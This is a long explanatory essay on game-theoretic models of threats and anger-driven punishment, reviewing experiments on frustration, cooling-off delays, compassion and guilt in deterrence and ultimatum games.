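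The second of these exists however hot-tempered she is, because a loss she expected doesn't frustrate her. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the same is true of every two-stage game of this kind, provided chance plays no part and no two outcomes are worth the same to the player choosing between them. This qualifies Frank's argument, because a threatener whom everyone knows to be vengeful can still lose her 10 dollars if she expects to lose it.

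There is also an equilibrium in which both players are unpredictable, the only one of the three in which anyone is punished. The threatener punishes 10 grabs out of 17, which makes grabbing and sharing equally good for the target, and the target shares with probability 0.15 + 0.015/θ. He shares 45 per cent of the time if θ is 0.05 and 30 per cent if θ is 0.1. A hotter temper brings more grabs here because a hot-tempered threatener must have lower expectations to be indifferent between punishing and not punishing. Battigalli and colleagues find the same pattern in a small ultimatum game.

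A threat can move the players from the resigned equilibrium to the one with sharing. Suppose both players expect the target to grab and the threatener to accept it, and she then announces that she will punish a grab. If he believes her, he plans to share. If she thinks he believes her, she now expects 13 dollars instead of 3, so a grab would frustrate her by 10 and she would punish it. The announcement makes her willing to punish by raising what she expects, without changing what anyone earns from each outcome. But the target may not believe her. If he ignores the message and she knows he will, she still expects 3 dollars and would not punish.

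The argument depends on when the expectation is measured. In the 2019 model, frustration is measured against what a player expected at the start of the game. Dufwenberg and colleagues instead use what she expected just before the other player's latest move. Suppose the threatener planned to send a threat, expected 13 dollars as a result, and then didn't send it. Under the older rule, a grab would still frustrate her by 10 and she would punish, so the target would share whether or not he received a message. Under the newer rule, her silence lowers her expectation to 3, and she accepts the grab. A message makes a difference only if expectations can change in this way during the game. In the abstract for a seminar in Amsterdam in May 2026, Dufwenberg and colleagues describe the model as dynamic and say that updated expectations make threats credible.

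Threats can make the target angry too. A target who expected 17 dollars and now sees that he can get at most 7 is frustrated by the 10-dollar loss. If his anger weight is above 0.054, he would rather grab and lose everything than let the threatener have 13 dollars. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that the players cannot settle into such a fight if both have definite plans. A threatener who foresaw the defiance and planned to punish it would expect to end up with nothing. Accepting would then give her 3 dollars more than she expected, so she would not be frustrated and would not punish.

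Whether a threat is carried out also depends on whom people blame. Battigalli and colleagues compare a person who lashes out at anyone when frustrated, one who blames only those whose actions caused the loss, and one who blames only those who meant to cause it. In the deterrence game, the threshold of 0.018 holds for the first two, because the target is the only other person there and he caused the loss. A threatener who judges intentions would not carry out her threat, because players in this kind of equilibrium never change their minds about what the others planned. She was certain that he planned to share, so she treats the grab as a slip and doesn't blame him. Battigalli and colleagues call the assumption that players never change their minds questionable, and few people would think that someone who had ignored a clear warning did so by accident.

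### The Virginia Tech experiment

*Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) gave an early account of the experiment that tested these ideas, and the February 2025 draft gives the fullest. The experiment had 294 participants in 16 sessions. In half of the sessions, threateners could send messages of up to 140 characters, saying anything that didn't identify the sender. Everyone played 20 rounds in the same role, with a new random partner each time. The game had five versions, in which accepting a grab left the threatener with between 1 and 5 dollars, and each version had a one-stage and a two-stage form. In the two-stage form, the target had to grab twice before the threatener could respond, though she could write to him after the first grab.

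In each round, Dufwenberg and colleagues also asked players how likely they thought the other was to share or punish, and how likely they were to do so themselves. In the sessions with messages, players answered again after the message. Everyone received a flat 5 dollars for answering, because paying for accurate predictions would have given players a reason to act in ways that made their predictions come true. Players could also pledge to answer honestly. Threateners decided whether to punish only after seeing a grab, because in the model someone who settles on a response in advance has not yet been frustrated.

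Targets shared in 58.2 per cent of games with messages and 40.8 per cent without. In the one-stage games, sharing was more common with messages at every cost of punishing.

| Cost of punishing | θ needed if she expected sharing | Sharing without messages | Sharing with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 0.005 | 68 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 2 dollars | 0.011 | 65 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 3 dollars | 0.018 | 35 per cent | 63 per cent |
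| 4 dollars | 0.025 | 14 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 5 dollars | 0.033 | 8 per cent | 25 per cent |

Sharing falls as the threshold rises, as the model predicts. This only weakly supports the model, because any theory in which people weigh their wish to punish against the cost would predict the same.

Messages also raised the pair's total earnings by about one dollar on average, as the threateners gained more than the targets lost. The total is 20 dollars after either sharing or an accepted grab, so the increase came entirely from a drop in games that ended in punishment, from about 18 per cent to 13.

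Dufwenberg and colleagues then sorted the messages by hand, counting a message as a threat if it conveyed an intention to punish. By this definition, 54 per cent of messages were threats. In the one-stage games, targets shared 65.8 per cent of the time after a threat and 46.4 per cent after any other message. When targets grabbed, threateners punished them 43.1 per cent of the time if they had sent a threat and 17.7 per cent if they had sent another message. Results were similar in the two-stage games, where targets shared 54.9 per cent of the time after a threat and 34.1 per cent after any other message, and threateners punished 43.2 and 23.2 per cent of the time, respectively.

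Players also seemed to learn. Between the first five rounds and the last five, sharing rose from 41 to 60 per cent of games and accepted grabs fell from 44 to 27 per cent. Punishment ended about 15 per cent of games overall, with no clear trend. It would have disappeared if everyone had settled into one of the two predictable equilibria.

### Did the threats cause the punishment?

The experimenters decided at random who could send messages, so the rise in sharing is good evidence that messages deter. But the participants who could send messages chose for themselves whether to threaten. Threateners punished 30.3 per cent of grabs in both conditions. In the one-stage games alone, they punished 29 per cent without messages and 28 per cent with them. The 28 per cent averages 43 per cent for people who had sent threats and 18 per cent for everyone else. We would expect these results if writing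 a threat changed nobody's behaviour and people who were already going to punish were more likely to write one.

A survey after the games gives some direct evidence of such sorting. People who had sent more threats said they were more willing to punish unfair treatment and less inclined to think that others mean well. Their answers may partly reflect what had just happened to them, since threateners in the message sessions also described themselves as more vengeful than threateners in the other sessions did.

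Dufwenberg and colleagues compared each threatener with herself across rounds, so fixed differences in character can't explain the result. After allowing for the cost of punishing, the odds that she would punish were about 3.4 times higher when she had sent a threat. But the threat may not have caused the difference, because she may have sent threats when she already felt like punishing.

Their main reply to the flat overall punishment rate is that it leaves out the most successful threateners. We can observe a threatener's choice to punish only when the target grabs. If the most determined threateners also wrote the most convincing messages, their targets would have shared, leaving milder people to face the grabs. Plans avoid this problem because every threatener stated one, whether or not the target grabbed. The plans also closely matched later choices (correlation 0.73).

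| Average stated probability, one-stage games | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener expects the target to share | 31 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Threatener plans to punish a grab | 38 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Target expects punishment after a grab | 41 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Target plans to share | 40 per cent | 55 per cent |

The plans give the model only modest support. Messages made threateners 7 percentage points more likely to say they would punish, and made targets 19 points more likely to expect punishment. Much of the deterrence therefore came from targets overestimating the danger, which is closer to successful bluffing than to a self-fulfilling threat. Threateners also lose nothing by stating a plan, and someone who has just written a threat may not want to admit that she won't carry it out.

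The change in plans is about as large as the model would predict. If the average expectations in the table applied to the version where punishing costs 3 dollars, messages would raise a threatener's frustration after a grab from about 3.1 to 4.5. The anger weight she needs to punish would then fall from 0.057 to 0.040, so only people with anger weights between those two values would switch to punishing.

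Dufwenberg and colleagues also found that threateners who had thought sharing more likely were more likely to punish a grab, even without any messages. This is their best evidence for the model, because once the target has grabbed, an earlier expectation gives no reason to punish to someone who cares only about money, or only about how evenly it is divided. But expectations don't account for much of the effect of threats. A threat multiplied the odds of punishment by 3.4, and still by about 2.8 once they allowed for the threatener's expectation. Either the answers measured expectations poorly, or threats are linked to punishment in some other way, such as a wish to keep one's word or the sorting described above. An experiment that assigned threats at random could help settle this.

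Threateners also rated their anger from 0 to 10 after the session. Their ratings averaged 4.6 for a grab in the one-stage game, and 3.2 for the first grab and 5.4 for the second in the two-stage game. Those who reported more anger had punished more often. People who had mostly sent threats were slightly angrier than those who had mostly written other things, but threateners as a whole were no angrier in games with messages than in games without them.

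### Other tests of the model

In *Promises and Punishment*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) tested the same model on 200 people with a game in which the person who might be punished can send a message. An investor has 5 dollars, and before she decides whether to keep or invest them, her partner may send her a message, such as a promise to share. If she invests, he divides 20 dollars, and in one version he gives her either 13 or 3. If he gives her 3, she can accept it or destroy everything.

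The investor could always have kept her 5 dollars, so she never expects less than that, and getting only 3 frustrates her by at least 2. If θ is above 0.088, she punishes the bad split even if she had planned not to invest. If θ is between 0.018 and 0.088, she punishes only if she had expected more, and a promise can raise her expectations. In the experiment, promises raised expectations, and investors punished more often when a promise had been broken. This avoids part of the problem with the threats experiment, since the people who punished had not written the messages. But they may also have punished their partners for lying, which doesn't require frustration about money.

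Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), in *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*, got mixed results from a small ultimatum game. The proposer chooses between a fairly even default split, which takes effect automatically, and a greedy offer, which the responder may reject. Responders who had thought the default more likely were more likely to reject the greedy offer. Responders also rejected it more often when they decided after seeing it than when they had to say in advance what they would do. This second result matters for threats because the timing of the decision would make no difference if only the final payoffs counted. In the model, timing matters because nobody can be angry about an offer they have not yet seen.

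Aina and colleagues also raised the amount that the responder would have received from the default. Losing a larger payoff should cause more frustration and more rejections, but the rejection rate didn't change significantly. The prediction assumed that responders who stood to gain more from the default were at least as hopeful of getting it, so the model could be right if they were less hopeful. But the result still counts against the model, because this was the experimenters' most direct attempt to increase frustration.

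Earlier experiments changed expectations more directly. In one that Battigalli and colleagues cite, Alan Sanfey told some students that a typical ultimatum offer was 4 to 5 dollars and told others that it was 1 to 2 dollars. Those given the higher figure rejected low offers more often. But people also learn what is normal from such information, so the students may have rejected low offers because they seemed unfair rather than because they were disappointing.

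This ambiguity bears on a disagreement with Sell and colleagues, who argue that anger depends on the treatment a person thinks she is owed. In the frustration model, someone who has been cheated so often that she expects it feels no anger the next time, whereas in Sell's theory she may be as angry as ever. Frans van Winden and his co-authors found some evidence on this in a game where one player takes part of another's income and the victim can respond by destroying it. The victim's anger depended on how far the amount taken exceeded what she had expected, and not significantly on how far it exceeded what she considered fair. Battigalli and colleagues accept that their model leaves out other sources of anger, and mention voters who were furious about the 2008 American bank bail-out, some of whom may not have lost any money by it.

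Tests of blame have also given conflicting results. In a 2018 experiment by Persson, bad luck could leave a person with less than he expected, and he could then punish someone else. People were frustrated, much as the model predicts, but didn't punish. Battigalli and colleagues take this to mean that people punish only those they blame. Aina and colleagues think it also counts against one version of the blame theory. In another experiment, by Gurdal and colleagues, people often punished agents who had made risky investments for them when the investments turned out badly, although the agents had no control over the result. So people sometimes punish someone for bad luck, at least when that person's decision exposed them to it.

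The model also assumes that the target knows how hot-tempered the threatener is. In an experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues, as Aina and colleagues describe it, people who rejected low offers looked angrier as they did so. Observers who saw only photographs, taken before the players knew anything about the game, could pick out those who would later reject greedy offers better than chance. Unlike the experiment with the scripted actress, this one suggests that strangers can learn something about a person's θ from her face, though a photograph taken before the game can't show what she expects to get from it.

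## Cooling and the fate of angry intentions

The formula for frustration has no term for time, so a threatener who expected 13 dollars in the deterrence game and was left with 3 would be as ready to punish a month later as on the day. Outside the laboratory, punishment often comes some time after the offence. A union has to ballot its members before it can strike, and a customer who swears he will sue has to find a lawyer. Cooling is the fall in anger, and in the wish to punish, as time passes after a provocation. How far a threatener has to cool before she would rather keep her 3 dollars depends on her anger weight θ. If θ is 0.05 and she was sure the target would share, she would at first give up as much as 8.50 dollars to destroy his 17. Punishing costs her only 3, so her anger has to fall by about two thirds before she would rather keep the money. If θ is 0.02, she would at first give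 up only 3.40 dollars, and a fall of 12 per cent is enough. Threats from mildly vengeful people should therefore lapse first, and a target who can delay the punishment has a reason to do so.

Cooling matters only if anger makes people punish. Someone who rejects low offers on principle should still reject them tomorrow. In *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game* (2024), Gröndal, Ask and Winblad had 143 adults in Sweden respond to offers with messages that became more insulting as the offers became less fair. People who reported more anger rejected more offers, but irritability, a tendency to be easily provoked, made no clear difference. This is evidence that anger contributes to rejections, but it doesn't show how much.

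### Predicting oneself

Anyone who makes a threat is also predicting what she will want to do if the target ignores it. The economist George Loewenstein has argued that people predict their own wants and behaviour badly when their emotional state is going to change, and he calls these mistakes hot-cold empathy gaps. A calm person underestimates how much anger, fear or desire will change her behaviour, while someone who already has one of these feelings mistakenly expects to go on wanting what she wants now.

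Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, distinguish expected emotions from immediate ones. Expected emotions are those a person predicts she will feel once she knows the outcome of a decision, such as regret at a bad investment. Standard economics can accommodate them, because predicted regret is one more consequence to weigh. Immediate emotions are those she feels while deciding. Rick and Loewenstein argue that immediate emotions, if strong enough, can affect behaviour without any weighing of consequences.

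In an experiment by Ariely and Loewenstein, men answered questions on a laptop, either in their ordinary state or while sexually aroused. The aroused men were less likely to say they would use a condom in future. They hadn't forgotten the risk, since they were just as likely as the other men to agree that withdrawal can fail to prevent pregnancy. The answers were hypothetical and the feeling wasn't anger, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about threats. But it does show that people can report different intentions while their beliefs about what will happen stay the same.

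A threatener can misjudge whether she will carry out her threat. If she makes it calmly, she may not realise how furious a grab will make her, and may carry out a punishment she had meant as a bluff. If she makes it in a rage, she may sincerely intend a punishment that she no longer wants when the time comes. Schelling's remark that nations sometimes threaten in earnest and then change their minds fits the second case.

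The Virginia Tech experiment gives no clear evidence of the first mistake. Threateners punished less often than they had planned to, so if anything they overestimated their willingness to punish. But most grabs happened in the versions where punishing was expensive, which would produce a gap like this even if every player had predicted her own behaviour perfectly.

### Ten minutes and a day

Researchers have tested cooling by making responders in the ultimatum game wait before they answer. Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg studied this in *Emotions, rejections, and cooling off in the ultimatum game* (2001), a University of Amsterdam working paper. In *Let me sleep on it* (2010), Grimm and Mengel paired 168 Maastricht University students to divide 10 euros. All responders saw the offer right away. Half answered immediately and then filled in a questionnaire, while the other half spent about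 ten minutes on the questionnaire before answering.

Responders rejected every offer of 1 euro without the wait, but only about a third after it. The wait didn't significantly change responses to offers above 2 euros. Grimm and Mengel used three questionnaires, one with bland questions such as the person's favourite colour, one like an intelligence test and one about social justice, and found no significant difference between them. Each condition had only 42 responders spread over all the possible offers, so the percentage for any one offer is based on few people.

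The delay made low offers much more profitable. At these rates of rejection, a proposer who offered 1 or 2 euros would have earned about 6 euros on average if the responder had to wait, and at most 1.30 if she didn't. Without the wait, an even split was the most profitable offer. The ten-minute wait made the responders' unspoken threat to reject low offers ineffective. Proposers may have partly foreseen this, because the instructions told them about the delay. They made somewhat more offers of 0 or 1 euro when the responder had to wait, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

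Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, tried a much longer delay with 1,250 online participants. Proposers could offer an even split of 10 euros or keep 8 and offer 2. Responders answered at once, and only then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later, when an email would take them back to the decision. One version paid cash, and the other replaced each euro with a lottery ticket that was worth one euro on average and had a small chance of winning 500. Oechssler and colleagues used the lottery to imitate high stakes, because people tend to prefer a small chance of a large prize to its average value.

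| Experiment | What the responder was offered | Delay | Rejected without delay | Rejected after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel | 1 euro of 10 | 10 minutes | 100 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Grimm and Mengel | 2 euros of 10 | 10 minutes | 84 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Oechssler and colleagues, cash | 2 euros of 10 | 24 hours | 43 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Oechssler and colleagues, lottery | 2 tickets of 10 | 24 hours | 28 per cent | 21 per cent |

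With cash, nine responders switched from rejecting the 8:2 offer to accepting it and six switched the other way, so total rejections barely changed. With lottery tickets, eleven switched to accepting and three to rejecting. Oechssler and colleagues call this drop significant, but their test was one-sided, checking only for a fall in rejections (p = 0.029). A two-sided test would give about 0.057. In the abstract of the 2015 published version, Schmitz, Roider and Oechssler say that cooling off reduced rejections in the lottery but no longer call the reduction significant.

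In the cash version, the threat of rejection still made an even split slightly more profitable after a day. Based on the final decisions, a proposer who kept 8 euros earned 4.85 euros on average, while one who split evenly earned 4.93. In the lottery version, the greedy offer already paid better before anyone had cooled off.

Most of the responders who changed their minds in the lottery gave a practical reason, such as that two tickets are better than none. One wrote that "the initial rejection resulted from my desire to pay player A back" and said reason had then won. But responders who had received the 8:2 offer still reported more anger when they made their final decision than those who had received an even split. Oechssler and colleagues didn't ask about anger at the first decision, so we don't know how much it had fallen.

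It is odd that a ten-minute wait had a larger effect than a whole day. Chance may explain part of this, since small experiments can exaggerate an effect. But the designs also differ. Grimm and Mengel's responders had said nothing before the wait, whereas responders in the internet experiment had already given an answer and had to contradict themselves to change it. Oechssler and colleagues say that reluctance to do so may have led them to underestimate the effect of cooling. A threatener is more like the internet responders, because she has already announced what she will do. If people dislike going back on an answer they gave to a web page, they presumably dislike going back on a threat even more, so cooling may undo an announced punishment less often than an unannounced one.

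Other experiments also find that people retaliate less after a delay. In *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013) found that responders in the ultimatum game rejected offers less often when they had to wait. Waiting had no effect in an investment game, where the second player decides how far to repay the first player's trust. Delay therefore seemed to weaken retaliation but not gratitude. In a follow-up study, responders who had waited were more satisfied and less disappointed. Yet more satisfied people were more likely to reject, the opposite of what we would expect if delay worked simply by improving their mood.

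Gagnon and Noussair (2020), in *Reciprocity Under Brief and Long-Time Delays*, studied much longer gaps in experiments where workers learned their wage and then chose how hard to work. Better-paid workers usually try harder, but this link was weaker among workers who chose their effort several weeks after learning their wage than among those who chose within a few hours. The change seemed to come from the low-paid workers. Resentment of a low wage may have faded with time, or people may simply have got used to their pay.

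### When waiting makes people less forgiving

Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014), in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, found the opposite effect for one kind of offer. They showed 204 British students 64 splits of £10, each supposedly proposed by a different student, and paid them for one chosen at random. The splits ranged from 50:50 to 90:10 in the proposer's favour. The students had to wait 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds after seeing each offer before they could answer.

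The experiment tested three theories. If the first impulse is to punish and reflection restrains it, people should accept more offers after a longer wait. If the first impulse is to take the money and refusing requires self-control, they should accept fewer. Ferguson and colleagues preferred a theory in which the impulse depends on how bad the offer is. A slightly unfair offer may be an honest misjudgement, and an earlier analysis of repeated games had found that being slow to anger and quick to forgive can be advantageous when intentions are uncertain. A grossly unfair offer leaves no such doubt, so people should reject it whether or not they have time to think.

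The results fit this last theory. Responders accepted fewer 60:40 offers when they had to wait longer. Waiting had no significant effect on acceptance of 70:30, 80:20 or 90:10 offers, and it made people slightly more likely to accept an even split. When the wait was one second, the quickest responders were the most likely to accept a 60:40 offer and to reject a 90:10 offer.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Ferguson and colleagues tested each of the five kinds of offer separately, and the result for 60:40 offers (p = 0.033) would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for running five tests. The correlations between speed and acceptance were also small, at about 0.2.

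Even so, the experiment conflicts with Grimm and Mengel's, and the size of the insult can't be the whole reason, because both experiments included offers of a tenth of the money. Responders treated those offers much the same after 15 seconds as after one, whereas a ten-minute delay cut rejections by two thirds. Ferguson and colleagues point to the length of the delay. A few seconds may be long enough to notice that 4 pounds is less than half, but not for anger at getting 1 pound to subside. They also point out that some earlier experiments asked people to reconsider, which can by itself make people change their answers. In the cash version of the internet experiment, for example, about one responder in six changed her mind about the 8:2 offer, though the changes nearly cancelled out.

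What people did while they waited may matter just as much. Ferguson's responders had the offer in front of them for the whole delay and nothing else to think about, whereas Grimm and Mengel's answered unrelated questions.

### Ways of spending the wait

*The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining* (Fabiansson and Denson, 2012) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues as a test of the old advice to count to ten. Students who had received an unfair offer had to write for either 30 seconds or two and a half minutes before responding. They wrote about a trip to the grocery store, what they were thinking or what they were feeling. After 30 seconds, the three groups punished about equally. After two and a half minutes, those who had written about their feelings punished more than the other two groups. A delay can evidently sustain a grievance if the person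 spends it going over how she feels.

Fabiansson and Denson first tested what anger does to bargaining. Students gave a short talk about their life goals over a video link to a stranger, who was actually a recorded actor. Half of them then got a message saying that their talk was poor and a waste of time. Later, all the students could choose between keeping 6 dollars while the stranger also got 6, or keeping 5 while the stranger got nothing and a third player got 5. Of the insulted students, 72 per cent gave up a dollar to leave the stranger with nothing, compared with 36 per cent of the others. They were no harsher to players who hadn't insulted them. This supports the view that people punish those they blame rather than whoever is nearest.

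Their second experiment compared two ways of managing the anger. All 87 students in the analysis received the insult. One group practised reappraisal, which means reinterpreting an upsetting event so that it hurts less. The experimenters warned these students beforehand that the stranger seemed to be in a bad mood, and afterwards had them write for 20 minutes about the talk as an outside observer might see it. The other group spent the 20 minutes on neutral subjects, such as the layout of a supermarket.

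Both groups reported similar anger while they wrote. But when they bargained with the person who had insulted them, the distracted students reported more anger than those who had reappraised. The distracted students' anger had cooled only while they weren't dealing with him. This is a problem for anyone who hopes time alone will defuse a threat, because carrying out a punishment usually means dealing with the offender again, or at least thinking about him.

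Reappraisal had little effect on punishment compared with distraction, however. Students who had reappraised made fairer offers to everyone (3.90 dollars on average, against 3.41), but they rejected about as many offers as the distracted students did. It seems that people can be less angry and still refuse a deal they consider unfair. Fabiansson and Denson suggest that, with so many offers to answer, some students may have followed a fixed rule of rejecting unfair ones. The experiment also had no group left to deal with the insult in its own way, so it can't show whether reappraisal and distraction both reduced punishment or neither did.

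Fabiansson and Denson also review other common advice about anger. Venting tends to maintain or increase anger, and exercise can make aggression more likely because it raises arousal. People who follow such advice could remain just as ready to punish.

The experiments suggest that a delay of minutes or longer weakens some threats, mainly when the angry person turns to something else and has a practical reason to settle. A grievance she keeps rehearsing can survive the same delay. A shared grievance would probably last even longer, since friends and allies can remind each other of it, and revenge killings among the Waorani went on far longer than anyone's burst of temper. But none of these experiments tested this. In the internet experiment, only one of the responders who changed their minds had discussed it with anyone during the day's wait. There is also some contrary evidence, since Oechssler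 and colleagues note that groups are more willing than individuals to accept unequal offers in the ultimatum game. Those groups were deciding about a sum of money, though, and had no history of injury.

### After the punishment

Angry people usually expect to feel better once they have got even. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), the psychologists Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert tested this with a game in which one player took advantage of the rest of the group. People predicted that punishing him would improve their mood, but those who punished him felt worse than those who had no chance to. The researchers attributed this partly to the punishers dwelling on the offender while the others moved on. People also failed to foresee that carrying out a punishment feels different from watching someone else do it.

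People make this kind of mistake outside revenge too. Rick and Loewenstein describe a study by Gilbert and others of passengers who had just missed a subway train. Other passengers, asked to imagine missing it, thought they would feel more regret if they missed it by one minute than by five. Among those who had actually missed it, the margin made no difference to their regret. People seem to excuse themselves faster than they expect to, and punishers may prevent this kind of quick recovery by continuing to think about the offender.

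The result may not hold for every kind of revenge. Punishers also care about how the offender responds, so an avenger who gets an apology might feel the relief she hoped for. Somebody who keeps thinking about an offender may feel foolish or guilty as well as angry, so prolonged bad feeling is not quite the same as prolonged anger.

The false expectation of relief makes threats more credible, because a threatener deciding whether to punish a grab weighs the relief she expects, and her disappointment comes only after she has punished. Punishing also harms her beyond the 3 dollars she loses in the table of payoffs. If she and the target have a second dispute, she may still be preoccupied with the first, and angrier than if she had never had the chance to punish him.

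## Compassion and guilt as brakes on punishment

A threatener who is still just as angry when the time comes to punish may hold back because she pities the target or knows she would feel guilty about hurting him. Compassion is a response to someone's suffering, whoever caused it, while guilt is a response to having helped cause it. A passer-by may feel compassion for a cyclist lying in the road, but only the driver who hit him has reason to feel guilty.

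In the deterrence game, a target who has grabbed 17 dollars isn't suffering. The threatener can feel compassion for him only if he is badly off for some other reason, or if she pictures him after the punishment. Suppose she feels compassion and values each dollar he keeps at 25 cents. Destroying his 17 dollars then costs her the equivalent of 4.25 dollars, on top of the 3 dollars she spends to punish him. If she had been sure he would share, she punishes only if her anger weight θ is above 0.043, compared with 0.018 without compassion. That would stop a mildly vengeful threatener even if her anger hadn't cooled.

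### Sympathy and leniency

In *Compassion for one reduces punishment for another*, Condon and DeSteno (2010) tested whether compassion for one person makes people more lenient towards someone else. Each of 44 students at Northeastern University in Boston sat between a man and a woman who were secretly working for the experimenters. All three did maths problems for money. When the experimenter went to fetch more cash, the man shredded his worksheets in front of the others. He claimed to have solved all 20 problems and collected the full payment. In a control group, he shredded nothing and claimed to have solved just one more problem than the student.

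The woman then left early. Before she went, some of the students who had seen the cheating watched her cry, with the help of eye drops, and heard her say that her brother had cancer. The other students heard only that she was late for a medical appointment. Each student then prepared a taste sample for the man, believing he would have to swallow whatever was in the cup. The instructions called for hot sauce, and he had indicated on a questionnaire that he strongly disliked spicy food.

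Students who had seen the cheating but not the tears poured the most sauce. Those who had seen both poured about as much as the control group, who had seen no cheating. Students who had watched the woman cry reported more compassion (an average of 3.10, against 2.52 for those who had seen only the cheating), and those who reported more compassion poured less. Sadness was unrelated to how much they poured.

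The groups had only about 15 students each, and the students rated their feelings after pouring the sauce, so some may have concluded from their own leniency that they felt sympathetic. The students also gave up nothing to punish the man, and he had cheated the experimenter rather than them. A threatener has lost something herself and has to give up more to punish.

In *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, Weng, Fox and colleagues (2015) gave one player 100 points, worth 10 dollars, to share or not with a player who had none. A third player watched and could spend up to 50 points of their own to punish the first player, who lost two points for each one spent. In a separate group, the third player could instead spend points to help the second player, who gained two points for each one spent. Everyone also filled in a questionnaire about how readily they felt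 concern for people in trouble.

Of the onlookers who could punish, 89 saw the first player give away a quarter of the points or less. Among them, the correlation between concern and punishment was zero. In the other group, more concerned people gave somewhat more to the victim. Among the 37 onlookers who punished, those with more concern took away less, but this was only a weak trend until Weng and colleagues controlled for other differences between people. The pattern came mainly from onlookers who had been stingy when they had points to share.

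In a second experiment, Weng and colleagues gave people two weeks of online training in either compassion meditation or reappraising upsetting events. The compassion group gave more to victims than the other group but punished offenders just as much. An earlier study they cite is closer to a threatener's position. In it, experienced meditators punished less than other people when they had received the unfair split themselves, but not when a stranger had received it. However, long-term meditators may differ from other people in many ways, and some live in retreats.

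Compassion therefore seems to increase help for victims more reliably than it reduces punishment. The large effect in the hot-sauce experiment may depend on feeling strong compassion in the moment, which a questionnaire about general character doesn't measure.

### When compassion makes people harsher

The cheat had not caused the woman's tears. Condon and DeSteno warned that the result might be different if he had, because pity for her could then add to the anger at him.

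Pfattheicher, Sassenrath and Keller (2019), in *Compassion magnifies third-party punishment*, found evidence that compassion can increase punishment. According to AllPsych's *More Compassionate People Can Prefer Harsher Punishments*, a popular summary of such research, participants considered cases of unjust suffering, including terrorist attacks, sexual assault and war. Those who felt more compassion for the victims also felt more outrage and favoured harsher punishment for the perpetrators, but only when the injustice was severe. Preferring a harsh sentence for a terrorist requires no sacrifice, so the finding doesn't show how much compassionate people would give up to punish someone.

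Research by Batson and others, which McCullough and colleagues review, suggests that anger on a stranger's behalf may require sympathy for that stranger. People who watched one stranger mistreat another became angry only if the experimenters had first led them to empathise with the victim.

Whether compassion restrains a threatener thus depends on whose suffering she has in mind. A union leader will want to call a strike if she thinks about the families living on reduced pay, but may hesitate if she thinks about the patients whose operations it would delay. Seeing the offender may not be enough to restrain punishment, because his face can remind people of what he did as easily as of what he might suffer. *Of facts and faces* describes three experiments in which 324 people could punish an offender or compensate his victim. In the first, a photograph of the victim led people to give more compensation,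 but a photograph of the offender led them to punish more.

### Measuring guilt

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, define guilt by how far one person lets another down. They start with the gap between the payoff the other person expected before play began and the payoff he received:

let-down = payoff he expected − payoff he received

If he received as much as he expected or more, the let-down is zero. The player then counts only the part that she could have avoided:

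guilt = let-down − smallest let-down she could have caused

She feels no guilt for losses that would have happened whatever she did. Her utility is her own money minus γ times her guilt, where γ measures how sensitive she is to letting the other person down. If several people are involved, she adds up her guilt towards each of them.

The guilt model is closely related to the anger model. Battigalli and colleagues note that both use the payoff a player initially expected as the reference point. The anger model uses the player's own expectation, while the guilt model uses the other person's. A threatener who feels both emotions will therefore be influenced by what she expected and by what she thinks the target expected.

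If the threatener accepts a grab, the target gets 17 dollars, the most he could have hoped for, so she feels no guilt. If she punishes, he gets nothing, and she has let him down by the full amount he expected. The table shows how this affects a threatener with a guilt weight of 0.2 who had been sure the target would share.

| Chance of punishment the target expected | What he expected from grabbing | Let-down if she punishes | She punishes if θ exceeds |
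|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 17.00 | 17.00 | 0.038 |
| 50 per cent | 8.50 | 8.50 | 0.028 |
| 59 per cent | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0.026 |

Without any guilt, the last figure would be 0.018. If a threat convinces the target that he has an even chance of being punished, the punisher feels half as much guilt for carrying it out. This fits the common excuse that someone had fair warning. But if the target cares only about money, a threat can't remove all the guilt. He grabs only if he expects at least the 7 dollars he could have had by sharing, so punishing him always lets him down by at least 7 dollars.

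At Virginia Tech, messages raised the average chance of punishment that targets expected from 41 per cent to 60 per cent. In the version of the game used here, that would reduce the average let-down from about 10 dollars to 6.80. The real reduction was probably smaller, because those percentages include targets who shared, and the targets who grabbed presumably thought punishment less likely.

The timing of the threat matters too. Battigalli and Dufwenberg measure expectations before play begins. If the threat is the first move and the target didn't see it coming, he started out expecting 17 dollars, so the warning doesn't reduce her guilt. The later version of the anger model avoids this problem by letting expectations change during play, and one could change the guilt model in the same way.

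### How guilt can enforce a threat

Guilt helps people keep promises because breaking a promise lets down the person who relied on it. But a threatener who backs down leaves the target with as much as he expected or more, so under this definition she has no reason to feel guilty toward him. She need not feel guilty about bluffing either. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) mention a poker player who never lies away from the table but isn't bothered by lying about his hand. They argue that their theory can explain why some lies trouble people while others don't.

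Guilt can make a threatener punish if other people were relying on her. Suppose each of her three allies expects to gain 10 dollars if she carries out the threat, because the next target will then leave them alone, and nothing if she backs down. Her guilt weight is 0.2 towards everyone, she isn't angry, and the target thought there was a 50% chance of punishment. If she accepts the grab, she keeps 3 dollars but lets her allies down by 30, so her utility is 3 − 6 = −3. If she punishes, she gets no money and lets the target down by 8.50, so her utility is −1.70. She therefore punishes, although she has no wish to hurt him. With only one or two allies, she would have backed down.

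A leader who has promised a large group that she will stand firm may carry out a threat long after her anger has gone, because she would feel guilty about letting them down. This guilt doesn't fade as anger does, since her followers would be just as disappointed if she backed down next week. But it depends on what they expect, so if they change their minds about the dispute, she can back down without feeling guilty.

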